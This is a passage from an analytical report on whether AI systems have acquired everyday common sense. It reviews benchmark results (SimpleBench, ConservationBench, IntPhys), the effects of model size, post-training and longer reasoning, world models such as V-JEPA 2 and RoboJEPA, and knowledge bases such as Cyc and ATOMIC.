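Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded the June 2026 result, which overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%. The September result comes from a copy of the leaderboard in *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit. The copy also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

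The human score is too imprecise to say when models overtook people. According to Tabbit, each of the nine participants answered 25 random questions, which makes 225 answers in total. If those answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) = 0.048

The plausible range for the human score therefore runs from about 79% to 88.5%, and it would be wider if the calculation allowed for differences between people. Every leading model since Gemini 3.1 Pro has scored within that range. The best models are now about as accurate on these questions as the human test-takers, who were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics.

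### Comparisons that change one thing

The SimpleBench leaderboard of November 2025 also contains several pairs of models that differ in only one or two known ways.

| Comparison | What changed | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B | Mainly size | 19.9% and 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 and its March 2025 update | Post-training | 18.9% and 27.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Post-training and longer thinking | 18.9% and 30.9% |
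| R1 and its May 2025 update | Post-training and longer thinking | 30.9% and 40.8% |
| o1 at medium and high effort | Longer thinking | 36.7% and 40.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on | Longer thinking | 44.9% and 46.4% |

The DeepSeek rows are the most useful because, by the company's account, all four models came from the same pretrained network, finished by December 2024. Within six months the score more than doubled, from 18.9% to 40.8%, without new pretraining. The March update did not use an extended thinking mode, so better post-training alone accounts for its 8.3-point gain. R1's gains combine post-training and longer thinking, because DeepSeek post-trained the model to think for longer.

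Longer thinking by itself added less, with gains of 3.4 points for o1 and 1.5 points (about three questions) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The standard prompt told Claude to think step by step even with its thinking mode off, so these figures compare more thinking with some thinking and understate the full effect of written reasoning.

Size appears to help little in the Llama row, where the model with nearly six times as many parameters scored 3.1 points higher. However, the smaller model had newer post-training, which narrows the gap. GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence that size helps. OpenAI presented it in early 2025 as a large step up in pretraining, without the long reasoning of the o1 series, and it scored 34.5%, about twice as high as GPT-4o. OpenAI had also changed the post-training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either. More recent models do not always score higher. GPT-5.1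 scored 53.2%, compared with 56.7% for GPT-5.

### Whether longer thinking helps with everyday questions

Tang's brainteasers come in 20 categories of five questions each, and one category has the same structure as the car wash question. In one question from that category, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the highest overall score, 80.3%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini tied for the lowest, at 39.7%.

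Tang tested two models with thinking switched off and on. Since the weights were presumably the same, the comparisons isolate the effect of longer thinking. With thinking on, GPT-5.4's score rose from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. On questions about what a speaker wants, GPT-5.4 gained 27 points and Claude gained 33. But GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on everyday physics, and Claude lost 20 on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word. On questions with hidden physical constraints, such as the one about the boat, GPT-5.4 gained 13 points and Claude lost 7.

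Tang calls this an "overthinking paradox" and suggests that a model can start with the right intuition and then reason its way to a wrong answer. That may happen, but the category scores rest on too few answers to establish it. Tang states that each model answered every question ten times, yet the paper lists totals out of 300 for 100 questions, which means three attempts each. The category scores also fit three attempts. Five questions would then give 15 answers per category, and 73% is 11 out of 15, whereas no whole number of answers out of 50 gives 73%. GPT-5.4 therefore gave four fewer correct answers in physics, and Claude gave one fewer on hidden constraints.

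The consistency scores, which count only questions that a model got right on every attempt, are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking fell from 80.3% to 74.0% by this measure, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 74.3% to 58.0%. If Opus had had the same 80.3% chance on every question, it would have got all three attempts right on only 52% of them (0.803³). Its errors were therefore concentrated in particular questions that it failed repeatedly, and a user who asked twice would often have got the same wrong answer. Haiku's errors were more often random. With ten attempts per question instead of three, both consistency scores would probably be lower.

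Tang did not give the questions to people, so there is no human baseline to check the answer key against, and some of its answers are debatable. One question is whether somebody whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or phone the provider. The key has "phone", but a person with mobile data could sensibly google the problem first. For three of the 100 questions, no model ever gave the answer in the key, and without human answers it is impossible to tell whether the models lack common sense there or the questions are bad.

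*Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for longer thinking. The team had GPT-4o-mini write chains of everyday events and turned these into questions, such as what the long-term outcome of an event would be after something unexpected interrupts it. A harder set of questions uses detective stories. The team compared ordinary models with versions that other developers had post-trained to reason at length.

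| Ordinary model and reasoning version | Main set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Open-O1 | 58.0% and 50.3% | 53.6% and 61.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and R1-distilled | 58.0% and 54.7% | 53.6% and 62.7% |
| Qwen2-7B and Marco-o1 | 58.1% and 52.1% | 54.7% and 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 60.7% and 56.7% | 54.8% and 52.0% |

All four reasoning versions did worse on the main set, but three did better on the harder one. Xiong's team also attributes the losses to overthinking. But every model had to write out its reasoning before it answered, so the models in each pair differ in post-training as well as in how long they reason, and extra training on mathematics could have damaged everyday judgement regardless of reasoning length. The gains are also doubtful, because those of Open-O1 and Marco-o1 came entirely from questions with several correct options, where one wrong choice reduces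 the score to zero. A model that learned to select fewer options would improve on such questions without understanding events any better.

The answer key is another weak point because a small model wrote the events. People agreed with the key about 90% of the time, but they could see the underlying chains.

Two other results from Xiong and colleagues separate the effects of size and post-training. Size made almost no difference among Qwen2.5 models, as those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 56.9%, 57.0% and 57.8% overall. Post-training on 8,386 examples similar to the main set greatly improved two small models' scores on that set. Their scores also improved somewhat on the detective stories, which they had not been trained on, so some of what they learned carried over to a different type of question.

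These are small models from 2024, and thinking modes have improved since. The newest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of elementary tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Across 18 models, extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a picture then reasons about the wrong scene.

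### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Robustness is easier to measure when a question can change without getting harder. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses such a question, which asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters.

If Alice has M sisters, her brother has M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. For example, if Alice has three brothers and six sisters, her brother has seven sisters. The number of brothers doesn't matter, and a person who sees why the answer is seven can solve the problem for any other small numbers.

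GPT-4 could not do this consistently. The researchers tried four pairs of numbers and ran each pair 60 times. GPT-4 was right nearly every time with one pair and almost never with another, though only the numbers had changed. Its average of 48% does not show this difference. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Most other models averaged below 40%, and some never gave a right answer.

To find out whether the models had trouble with the arithmetic or with family relations, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the problem's first sentence but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), or how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had failed the original problem did well on all three questions, and their scores no longer varied widely with the numbers used. The last question has the same answer as the original, so the models could evidently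 count Alice as a girl but often failed to count her as her brother's sister.

Later models did better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the problem became public, solved it almost every time. But it did badly on a closely related version with both Alice and her brother Bob, which the researchers had not yet published. To test whether training on leaked questions could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that problem, but it still did badly on the one with Alice and Bob. This shows that training on a problem can produce a near-perfect score without teaching the general rule, though it does not prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had seen the problem in training.

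Models with longer thinking did better on versions of the problem that were less likely to have leaked into training data. DeepSeek R1 averaged 58.8% on a version that replaces the siblings with friends. V3, made from the same pretrained network, stayed well below 20% on that version and two harder ones, so the difference came from post-training and longer thinking together. But R1's score still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed. Only OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little, and contamination could be the reason, since OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

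The same experiment allows a rare comparison of model sizes with post-training held roughly constant, because DeepSeek had trained several smaller models on reasoning that R1 wrote. On the problem about friends, the Llama version with eight billion parameters got 15.0% and the one with 70 billion got 53.7%. But the Qwen version with seven billion parameters got 10.7% and the one with 32 billion got only 0.3%, though the latter got 72.6% on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. None of the models tested dates from 2026, so these results do not show whether the best current models still get such problems wrong.

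### Why the scores rose

Contamination explains part of the gains. The Llama experiment shows how it works, and old tests such as HellaSwag have been on the web for seven years. But contamination cannot explain all of the gains, because models also do well on unpublished questions. In May and June 2026, Kelly's team wrote new prompts for *Humanity's First Exam* and kept only those that at least one of five recent models failed at least once in four tries. The team published only about a fifth of the test, on 24 November. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt.

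Targeted patching is harder to rule out. Developers can collect famous failures, write thousands of similar questions and train on those, without any test question leaking. If the patches are narrow, as with Choi's shirt and trousers, small variations should expose them. *Humanity's First Exam* groups its 544 prompts into 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. When models had to answer every variant correctly on every attempt, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

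So narrow patches cannot account for most of the best models' performance, but these models still make errors in about one family in seven. Kelly and colleagues trace 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and only four of the 136 families test commonsense and physical reasoning, so most of these errors don't involve common sense as this report uses the term. CORE-100 remains the better test of hidden constraints.

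A patch that covers enough cases is also hard to tell apart from learning. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 invented situations in which some object has to be present. If the model then handles a situation unlike any of them, it has learned the general point, even though the developer set out to teach it. Choi's premise that added examples do not teach the general ability is true of the Llama experiment, but Xiong's fine-tuning results count somewhat against it, because the gains carried over modestly to detective stories.

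The clearest sign of general learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that has little to do with everyday knowledge. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The games require a model to cope with situations it has never faced, which Choi describes as the purpose of common sense.

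Nobody outside the companies knows which kind of scale produced this jump. Several smaller or cheaper models released in the same months still score close to zero. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 2.82% in October, although it scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of static puzzles. Size could be the reason, but models of different sizes also differ in post-training and in how long they think.

The most direct evidence is for better training methods. DeepSeek's scores doubled on the same pretrained network, UNICORN came close to the human score on HellaSwag with 11 billion parameters, and Chinchilla beat a model four times its size. This evidence is mostly from 2025 and earlier, and none of it shows that better methods would work as well on a weak pretrained model.

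### Why both sides can claim the same record

One reason is that the effects of pretraining and post-training multiply. Suppose a model has learned the relevant fact in 60% of cases and uses what it has learned half the time. Leaving lucky guesses aside, it will be right in 30% of cases. Better pretraining that raises the first figure to 90% would bring it to 45%, a gain of 15 points. Better post-training that raises the second figure to 90% would bring it to 54%, a gain of 24. Both together would bring it to 81%, a gain of 51, which is 12 more than the sum of the separate gains. Those 12 points depend on both changes, so an advocate of larger models and an advocate of better methods can each correctly count them towards the gain from their preferred approach.

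The way researchers build tests also gives both sceptics and optimists evidence to cite. HellaSwag, SaliTrap and *Humanity's First Exam* all selected questions that existing models got wrong, so each started with a gap. Sceptics can point out that there has always been another simple test that models fail. Optimists can point to the later rise in scores, but part of that rise also comes from how the questions were selected. A new model will often get right a question that an earlier one missed by chance, even if the new model is no better overall.

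The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as "scale". Sutton's definition covers nearly everything that raised these scores, including the reinforcement learning behind R1 and the extra thinking at high effort, because these are general methods that use more computing power. By Choi's definition, much of it was a departure from brute force, because developers stopped relying on next-word prediction alone and began to choose what models should practise. The results refute the claim that models could not reach human averages on tests of this kind, but they don't show that pretraining larger networks would have been enough, since developers also changed the further training and the thinking time.

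Sutton does not think language models clearly support his own argument. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they use massive computing power but also learn a great deal of human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

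## Learning how objects behave from video and action

A video of somebody making breakfast shows things that few people would bother to write down, such as that the banana is yellow and that the milk stays in the jug until the jug tips. Video could therefore supply much of what text leaves out. Some researchers go further and argue that machines must learn physical common sense by watching and acting, because text alone cannot teach it.

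### The case for world models and the case against

The best-known advocate of this approach is Yann LeCun, who wants to build AI around world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change, often from video and actions. In LeCun's proposal, which *VJEPA* (2026) summarises, an agent learns to predict at several levels of detail and over several timescales, then plans with those predictions. Transformer describes this as a bet that a system can learn how the world works by observing it, and a separate bet that it should also learn from the consequences of its own actions.

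Investors have put a lot of money into the idea. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised over a billion dollars without any plans for revenue, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raised a billion, and Odyssey raised $310 million. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

Others argue that language models already learn enough about the physical world. In 2022 researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the rules or the board, and found that its internal activity represented the board. Vision-language models take images or video as well as text, so they no longer have to rely on written descriptions. But a more recent study found that a model could predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly while its internal map of the city contained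 impossible routes.

Learning from experience is not necessarily efficient either. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, yet Transformer notes that one might still drive in circles for no apparent reason.

### Does poured water keep its volume?

Young children often think that pouring water from a short, wide glass into a tall, narrow one increases the amount of water. Psychologists call the understanding that the amount stays the same "conservation". *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 112 vision-language models for this understanding with a benchmark called ConservationBench.

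The team filmed 192 videos in which a quantity stays the same while its appearance changes. Someone spreads out a row of coins, moves a straw, pours liquid into a glass of another shape, or flattens a ball of playdough. Each video has a matched control in which the quantity does change, because the person adds a coin, lengthens an extendable straw, leaves some liquid in the first glass, or keeps some playdough in their hand. Models saw 3 to 16 still frames and chose one of three answers, such as "the upper row has more", "the lower row has more" or "they are the same". Guessing would score 33.3%.

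Average scores ranged from about 20% to 69%. Six people answered a sample of the questions and got 98% right.

| Model | Quantity unchanged | Quantity changed | Average | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 69.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 83.0% | 46.4% | 64.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 63.7% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 60.4% | 37.2% |
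| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4% | 2.5% | 49.4% | 1.6% |
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 96.7% |

The InternVL model in the table has only one billion parameters. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the unchanged quantities and came 20th overall, apparently by answering "the same" almost every time. Across all 112 models, those that did better on one half of the test tended to do worse on the other (a correlation of −0.51). This suggests that the models differed more in how readily they answered "the same" than in what they noticed in the videos. When Luo's team replaced the frames with blank white images, 62 models still answered "the same" more than 70% of the time.

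The paper's title is too strong for the best models, though. Luo and colleagues report that only three models beat chance at getting both versions right, but they use 33.3% as the chance level, which is correct for a single question. Somebody guessing would get both right one time in nine, or 11.1%. By that standard, 27 of the models beat chance, the best four by a wide margin. They evidently extract some information from the frames, though far less than people do.

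One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors resembles the car wash mistake. In a video where some liquid stayed behind, the model wrote that both glasses held liquid at the end, "suggesting the original liquid was divided between them". It then compared the liquid levels and answered that the amounts were the same.

### Whether larger models conserve better

Among models with one to 76 billion parameters, size accounted for only 1.9% of the variation in scores on the unchanged quantities (R² = 0.019). This is weak evidence that scaling doesn't improve understanding, because a model can easily pass that half of the test by always answering "the same". On the changed quantities, where that habit fails, larger models did somewhat better, and size accounted for 23.9% of the variation (R² = 0.239).

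Luo's team takes this as a sign that scale pushes models towards answering that the quantity has changed. If that were the only effect, larger models should have lost as much on the unchanged half as they gained on the changed half, and they did not. The result is consistent with a modest real benefit from size. However, the models also differ in age and training, and more than half of them are versions of InternVL, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

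Larger models within one generation don't always do better. Among the InternVL-3 models trained to follow instructions, the one with one billion parameters got both answers right in 0.3% of pairs. The share was between 7% and 9% at eight to 14 billion parameters and 30% at 38 billion, but it fell to 15% at 78 billion.

Other remedies helped little. Giving the models more frames did not reliably help, and asking them to describe the events before answering lowered their scores on coins and straws. For liquid and playdough, frames that people had picked as the most informative worked worse than frames taken at regular intervals. Cosmos Reason, which its developers had post-trained on physical common sense, made the same kinds of mistakes.

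Written captions changed the models' bias but did not remove it. With captions, 12 models were right 68% to 80% of the time when the amount of liquid or playdough had changed, but less than 5% of the time when it had not. A model that did poorly on the same test wrote the captions, although people checked them.

The study's strongest models date from 2025, and there appear to be no published ConservationBench results for the leading models of late 2026. The newer models may do much better, since the best of them rarely failed the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, some of which use pictures.

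### Newer models and newer videos

*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on recent models. It tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on questions about real and AI-generated videos. In one task, models saw the beginning of an event and chose what would happen next. The wrong options could be very close to the right one, such as an object stopping just before a line instead of exactly on it. In another task, the question changed a condition, for example by replacing an icy surface with a cobbled road.

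| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put shuffled frames in order | 41.3% | 82.7% | 52.0% | 90.7% |
| Explain what caused an event | 56.8% | 77.6% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| Predict what happens next | 48.2% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 58.5% |
| Predict the effect of a changed condition | 33.6% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 49.6% |
| Recognise that the video does not settle the answer | 76.1% | 60.0% | 47.2% | 56.7% |

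Within a year, both companies' models became far better at working out the order of events. They improved much less at prediction, and GPT-6 Sol was worse than its predecessor at recognising when a video doesn't show enough to settle the answer. This ability matters for a robot, which can't see how slippery a floor is and should slow down when that is uncertain.

Peng's team did not report human scores, so some of the missing points may be due to ambiguous questions. The questions about changed conditions are the most likely to be ambiguous, because Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write them and there is no footage of what would have happened on the cobbled road.

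*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested six models, and the best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 50.4%. This lower score is less relevant to everyday judgement because more than three quarters of the questions require a numerical estimate, such as the kinetic energy of a hand during a bicycle repair. Most people with good physical common sense could not calculate that.

Some errors are much more obvious. In *PhyGround* (2026), people rated a frisbee's fall in an AI-generated video 1 out of 5, meaning completely unrealistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it a 5 and described the fall as consistent with gravity, though this is a single hand-picked example.

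### How a world model learns and plans

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a good example because its developers published the whole procedure. They trained it in two stages, first on videos of all kinds and then on videos of a robot arm (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, *V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

The first stage used more than a million hours of internet video. A network called the encoder turns each small patch of a clip into a list of numbers that describes it. Training hides some of the patches, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the numbers for the hidden patches from the visible ones. The loss is the average absolute difference between the predicted numbers and the encoder's numbers for the hidden patches.

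V-JEPA 2 predicts these descriptions instead of the pixels because much of a picture is unpredictable. For example, nobody can predict exactly how each leaf on a tree will move, and a network trained to predict every pixel would use much of its capacity on the leaves. Descriptions can leave out such details and keep the path of a moving ball.

An encoder that gave every patch the same description would make this prediction trivially easy. To prevent this, a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces the target descriptions, and training doesn't adjust that copy to reduce the loss.

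A model trained this way can predict what is missing from a video but cannot predict the effects of a particular action. In the second stage, Assran's team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. The predictor takes the current frame, the state of the arm and an action, and outputs a description of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. Seven numbers specify the action: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

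To use the model, somebody gives the robot a photograph of the goal, for example a cup on a plate. The planner then looks for the sequence of actions a that minimises

distance(a) = ‖P(a, s, z) − g‖₁

Here s is the state of the arm, z describes the current frame, P is the predictor's forecast and g describes the goal photograph. The double bars mean adding up the absolute differences. V-JEPA 2 uses about 360,000 numbers per frame, but if it used only three, the goal might be (4, 1, 0). If the model then predicted (3, 1, 1) after a move to the left and (1, 1, 0) after a move to the right, the distances would be 2 and 3, so the planner would choose left.

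The planner starts with 800 random candidates, keeps the best ones, draws new candidates similar to those, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the first action, takes another picture, and plans again. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, compared with four minutes for Cosmos, a model that generates video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, also cites evidence that learning to predict, rather than to reconstruct the picture, makes a model's descriptions useful for choosing actions.

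Assran and colleagues tried the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, which learns by imitating recorded robot movements, succeeded in 15% and 10%. These figures are rough because each task had only 20 trials. The researchers also helped the robot by giving it photographs of two intermediate steps as well as the goal, and by trying different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

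### Recognising an impossible event

Researchers rarely test world models and language models on the same benchmarks, but they have tested both on IntPhys and its successor. These benchmarks use short videos of possible and impossible events, so guessing scores 50%. In one scene, a ball rolls towards a brick obstacle and either bounces off it or passes through it.

Researchers ask language models whether an event is plausible, but for video predictors they measure surprise, the gap between the model's prediction and what the video showed next. An impossible event should produce more surprise than a possible one. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that the method comes from developmental psychology, where researchers time how long infants look at an event.

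| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, unreleased answers |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 92.4% |

The figures come from *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). The video predictors were far ahead on the original test, which has simple scenes. This is good evidence that prediction from video can teach basic facts, such as that hidden objects continue to exist. Their lead disappeared on IntPhys 2, which has realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer.

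Part of the drop may be due to limited memory, because a predictor that handles only a short stretch of video at a time can lose track of a hidden object even if it has learned that objects persist. The comparison also isn't exact, since measuring surprise and asking a yes-or-no question are different tasks. Even so, neither approach came close to human performance in realistic scenes in 2025.

### What robots could do in 2026

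The newest example is RoboJEPA, a larger family of world models from Meta. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026, *RoboJEPA*) trained predictors with 22 million to eight billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They then tested the models on a real robot arm, giving them one photograph of the goal and no intermediate steps.

For context, the team also tested two vision-language-action models, which developers make by training a vision-language model to output robot movements.

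| System | Grasp an object | Lift it | Pick it up and place it |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST (language-based) | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 (language-based) | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Neither approach wins overall, and Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, because the language-based models received written instructions instead of a photograph and had their final training on the same type of robot as in the test. Oddly, π0.5 could pick up an object and place it, but failed every time it was told to lift one. The team suspects that the word "lift" was rare in the model's training data. If so, the robot was able to lift objects but failed because the model hadn't learned the word well enough.

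Many robot failures have little to do with common sense. A gripper that misses the rim of a cup by a centimetre is inaccurate, as a clumsy person might be. Other failures are more closely related to common sense. RoboJEPA's smaller models often opened the gripper on the way and dropped the object, while models with at least two billion parameters kept the gripper closed. In a simulated kitchen, models with fewer than 300 million parameters got stuck behind an appliance between the arm and its goal.

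These abilities appeared in a clear order as training used more computing power. The models could move the arm to a given position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and do so while holding an object after about three times as many. Getting around the appliance took between 10²¹ and 10²² operations. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²² operations, even though the team counted any movement in the right direction as a success.

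### Scaling a different kind of data

World models don't avoid scaling, and RoboJEPA follows a scaling law much like the one for text. Zholus's team fitted this formula to the smaller models:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

L is the error when the model predicts nine steps ahead, and C is the number of operations used in training. E is again the floor, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The formula closely predicted the errors of the two largest models. Models with lower error also planned better, once the researchers had trained them to predict further ahead.

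The same formula shows the limits of size. On real robot video, E, the floor on the error, is 0.218. With the published constants, the largest training run (9.5 × 10²² operations) should have an error of about 0.223, so a much larger run of the same kind could reduce it only slightly. The longer-range training lowered the floor, so, as with language models, a change of method achieved something that more computing power alone would not have.

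Choi's complaint that language models need vastly more input than a child also applies to these systems. At 14 waking hours a day, a person would need about 196 years to watch V-JEPA 2's million hours of video. Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly where GPT-2 was, and a leap like the one language models have made since then would take much more data. First-person video of ordinary chores, the most useful kind, is scarce, so startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

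Researchers are also combining the two approaches. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) describes one system that adds prediction of this kind to a vision-language model, and another whose predictor starts from the weights of Qwen, a language model. V-JEPA 2 can answer questions about videos once developers connect it to a language model. Developers can therefore use both text and video, and mainly have to decide how much of each to use and what to train the model to predict.

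Even accurate prediction would leave out part of common sense. RoboJEPA's planner compares only the last predicted frame with the goal photograph. If two plans both end with a full cup on the shelf, but one carries the cup over somebody's laptop, the planner doesn't favor the safer one. A person would avoid the laptop without being told, but the robot's developers have to find a way to make the planner avoid it.

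## Writing everyday knowledge and norms down for machines

The most direct way to keep a robot from carrying a full cup over a laptop is to give it a rule against it. Researchers have tried to supply common sense this way since McCarthy's time, first by writing rules in formal logic and later by collecting statements in plain English and training neural networks on them. Choi's teams did much of the later work, which is the main alternative to brute-force scale that she offered in her talk.

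### Cyc's hand-written rules

Cyc is a collection of everyday rules that the company Cycorp has been writing for four decades. The company's staff look for places where a writer relies on the reader's common sense, as Lenat and Marcus explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). If someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head was still wet", the reader knows that the wet head is the horse's, because barns don't have heads. A staff member writes this down, generalises it as far as possible (animals have heads, normally one each) and translates it into logic. Software then flags any existing rules that conflict with the new one.

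Cyc answers questions by combining rules. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks whether that person is smiling. The relevant rules are that a daughter is her parent's child, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction, so it answers yes. It can then list every step and the source of each rule, which a language model cannot reliably do.

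Almost every rule has exceptions, though, and a longer argument is more likely to run into one. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time. Cyc partly makes up for this by collecting arguments on both sides and preferring the more specific ones. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if a Spaniard named Fred lives in Vitoria, where Lenat and Marcus say most people speak Basque, Cyc concludes that he probably speaks Basque.

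Cyc contains tens of millions of rules and took about 2,000 person-years to write. Larger teams generally got less done. A logic that can express nearly anything people say is also very slow to reason with. Cyc's general-purpose reasoner ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one for chains of locations. Even so, Lenat and Marcus concede that its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and that it handles ordinary language less well than ChatGPT did in 2023.

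### ATOMIC and COMET

Choi's teams also wrote knowledge down, but without formal logic. For *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018), they took about 24,000 short descriptions of events from stories, books and lists of idioms, and paid online workers to answer questions about each event in their own words. This produced 877,108 if-then statements of nine types. Asking people directly avoided reporting bias, since the workers had to state what writers usually leave out.

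The entry for "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment" includes these statements:

| Type of statement | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why X did it | To be nice |
| How X will feel | Good |
| How Y will feel | Flattered |
| What X will want to do next | Chat with Y |
| What will happen to Y | Y will smile |
| What Y will want to do next | Return the compliment |
| How others will see X | As caring |

The other two types cover what X has to do beforehand and what happens to X as a result. For example, X needs to put coffee in the filter before making Y's coffee, and gets thanked afterwards.

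A list covers only the events on it. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, therefore trained a language model on the entries. Given an event and a type of statement, the model learns to predict the words that complete the statement, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining. It can then complete statements about events it was not trained on. People judged 77.5% of its first answers plausible, compared with 86.2% of the human-written entries.

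COMET also relied on ordinary pretraining. When it gave ten answers per question, people accepted 56.5% of them, but only 49.5% when the model had been trained on ATOMIC alone, without pretraining. So the ATOMIC statements taught the model a task, and part of what it knew came from raw text.

Neither the list nor the model handles hidden constraints well, because each entry describes what is typical of an event without its context. A hypothetical entry for "PersonX goes to the car wash" might list bringing a car as a requirement. That is correct if X wants a clean car but not if X wants to buy a gift card, and the entry has no information about which case applies.

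### Symbolic knowledge distillation

Paying people to write statements is slow, so West, Bhagavatula and colleagues had a large model write them instead in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021).

1. **Generate.** GPT-3 read sample events and wrote 165,000 new ones. For each event and each of seven types of statement, it then wrote ten answers. About 6.5 million distinct statements remained after the team removed duplicates and fragments.
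2. **Filter.** People judged 10,000 of the statements, and the team used these judgements to train a second network, the critic, to recognise bad ones. One bad statement was that X cannot find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing a shirt.
3. **Train.** A small model, GPT-2 XL, learned from the statements that the critic had accepted.

The first two steps together amount to sampling from a better teacher:

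P(x) ∝ P_L(x | p) × A(x)

P_L(x | p) is the probability that the large model writes statement x after prompt p. A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts the statement and 0 if it doesn't, which removes rejected statements and keeps the relative frequency of the others.

Generating the statements cost about $6,000, compared with an estimated $40,000 for the comparable human-written ones. People accepted 78.5% of them before filtering and 86.8% of the human-written ones. At its strictest setting, the critic left 2.5 million statements, of which people accepted 96.4%. By these figures, it discarded more than half of the acceptable statements, reducing them from about 5.1 million to 2.4 million. West and colleagues found that the remaining statements were more varied in wording, but this doesn't show whether statements about unusual situations were kept as often as those about common ones.

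They then asked people to judge what each model wrote about new events.

| Model | Statements that people accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL without extra training | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 XL trained on all the generated statements | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 XL trained on human-written statements | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 XL trained on the strictly filtered statements | 87.5% |

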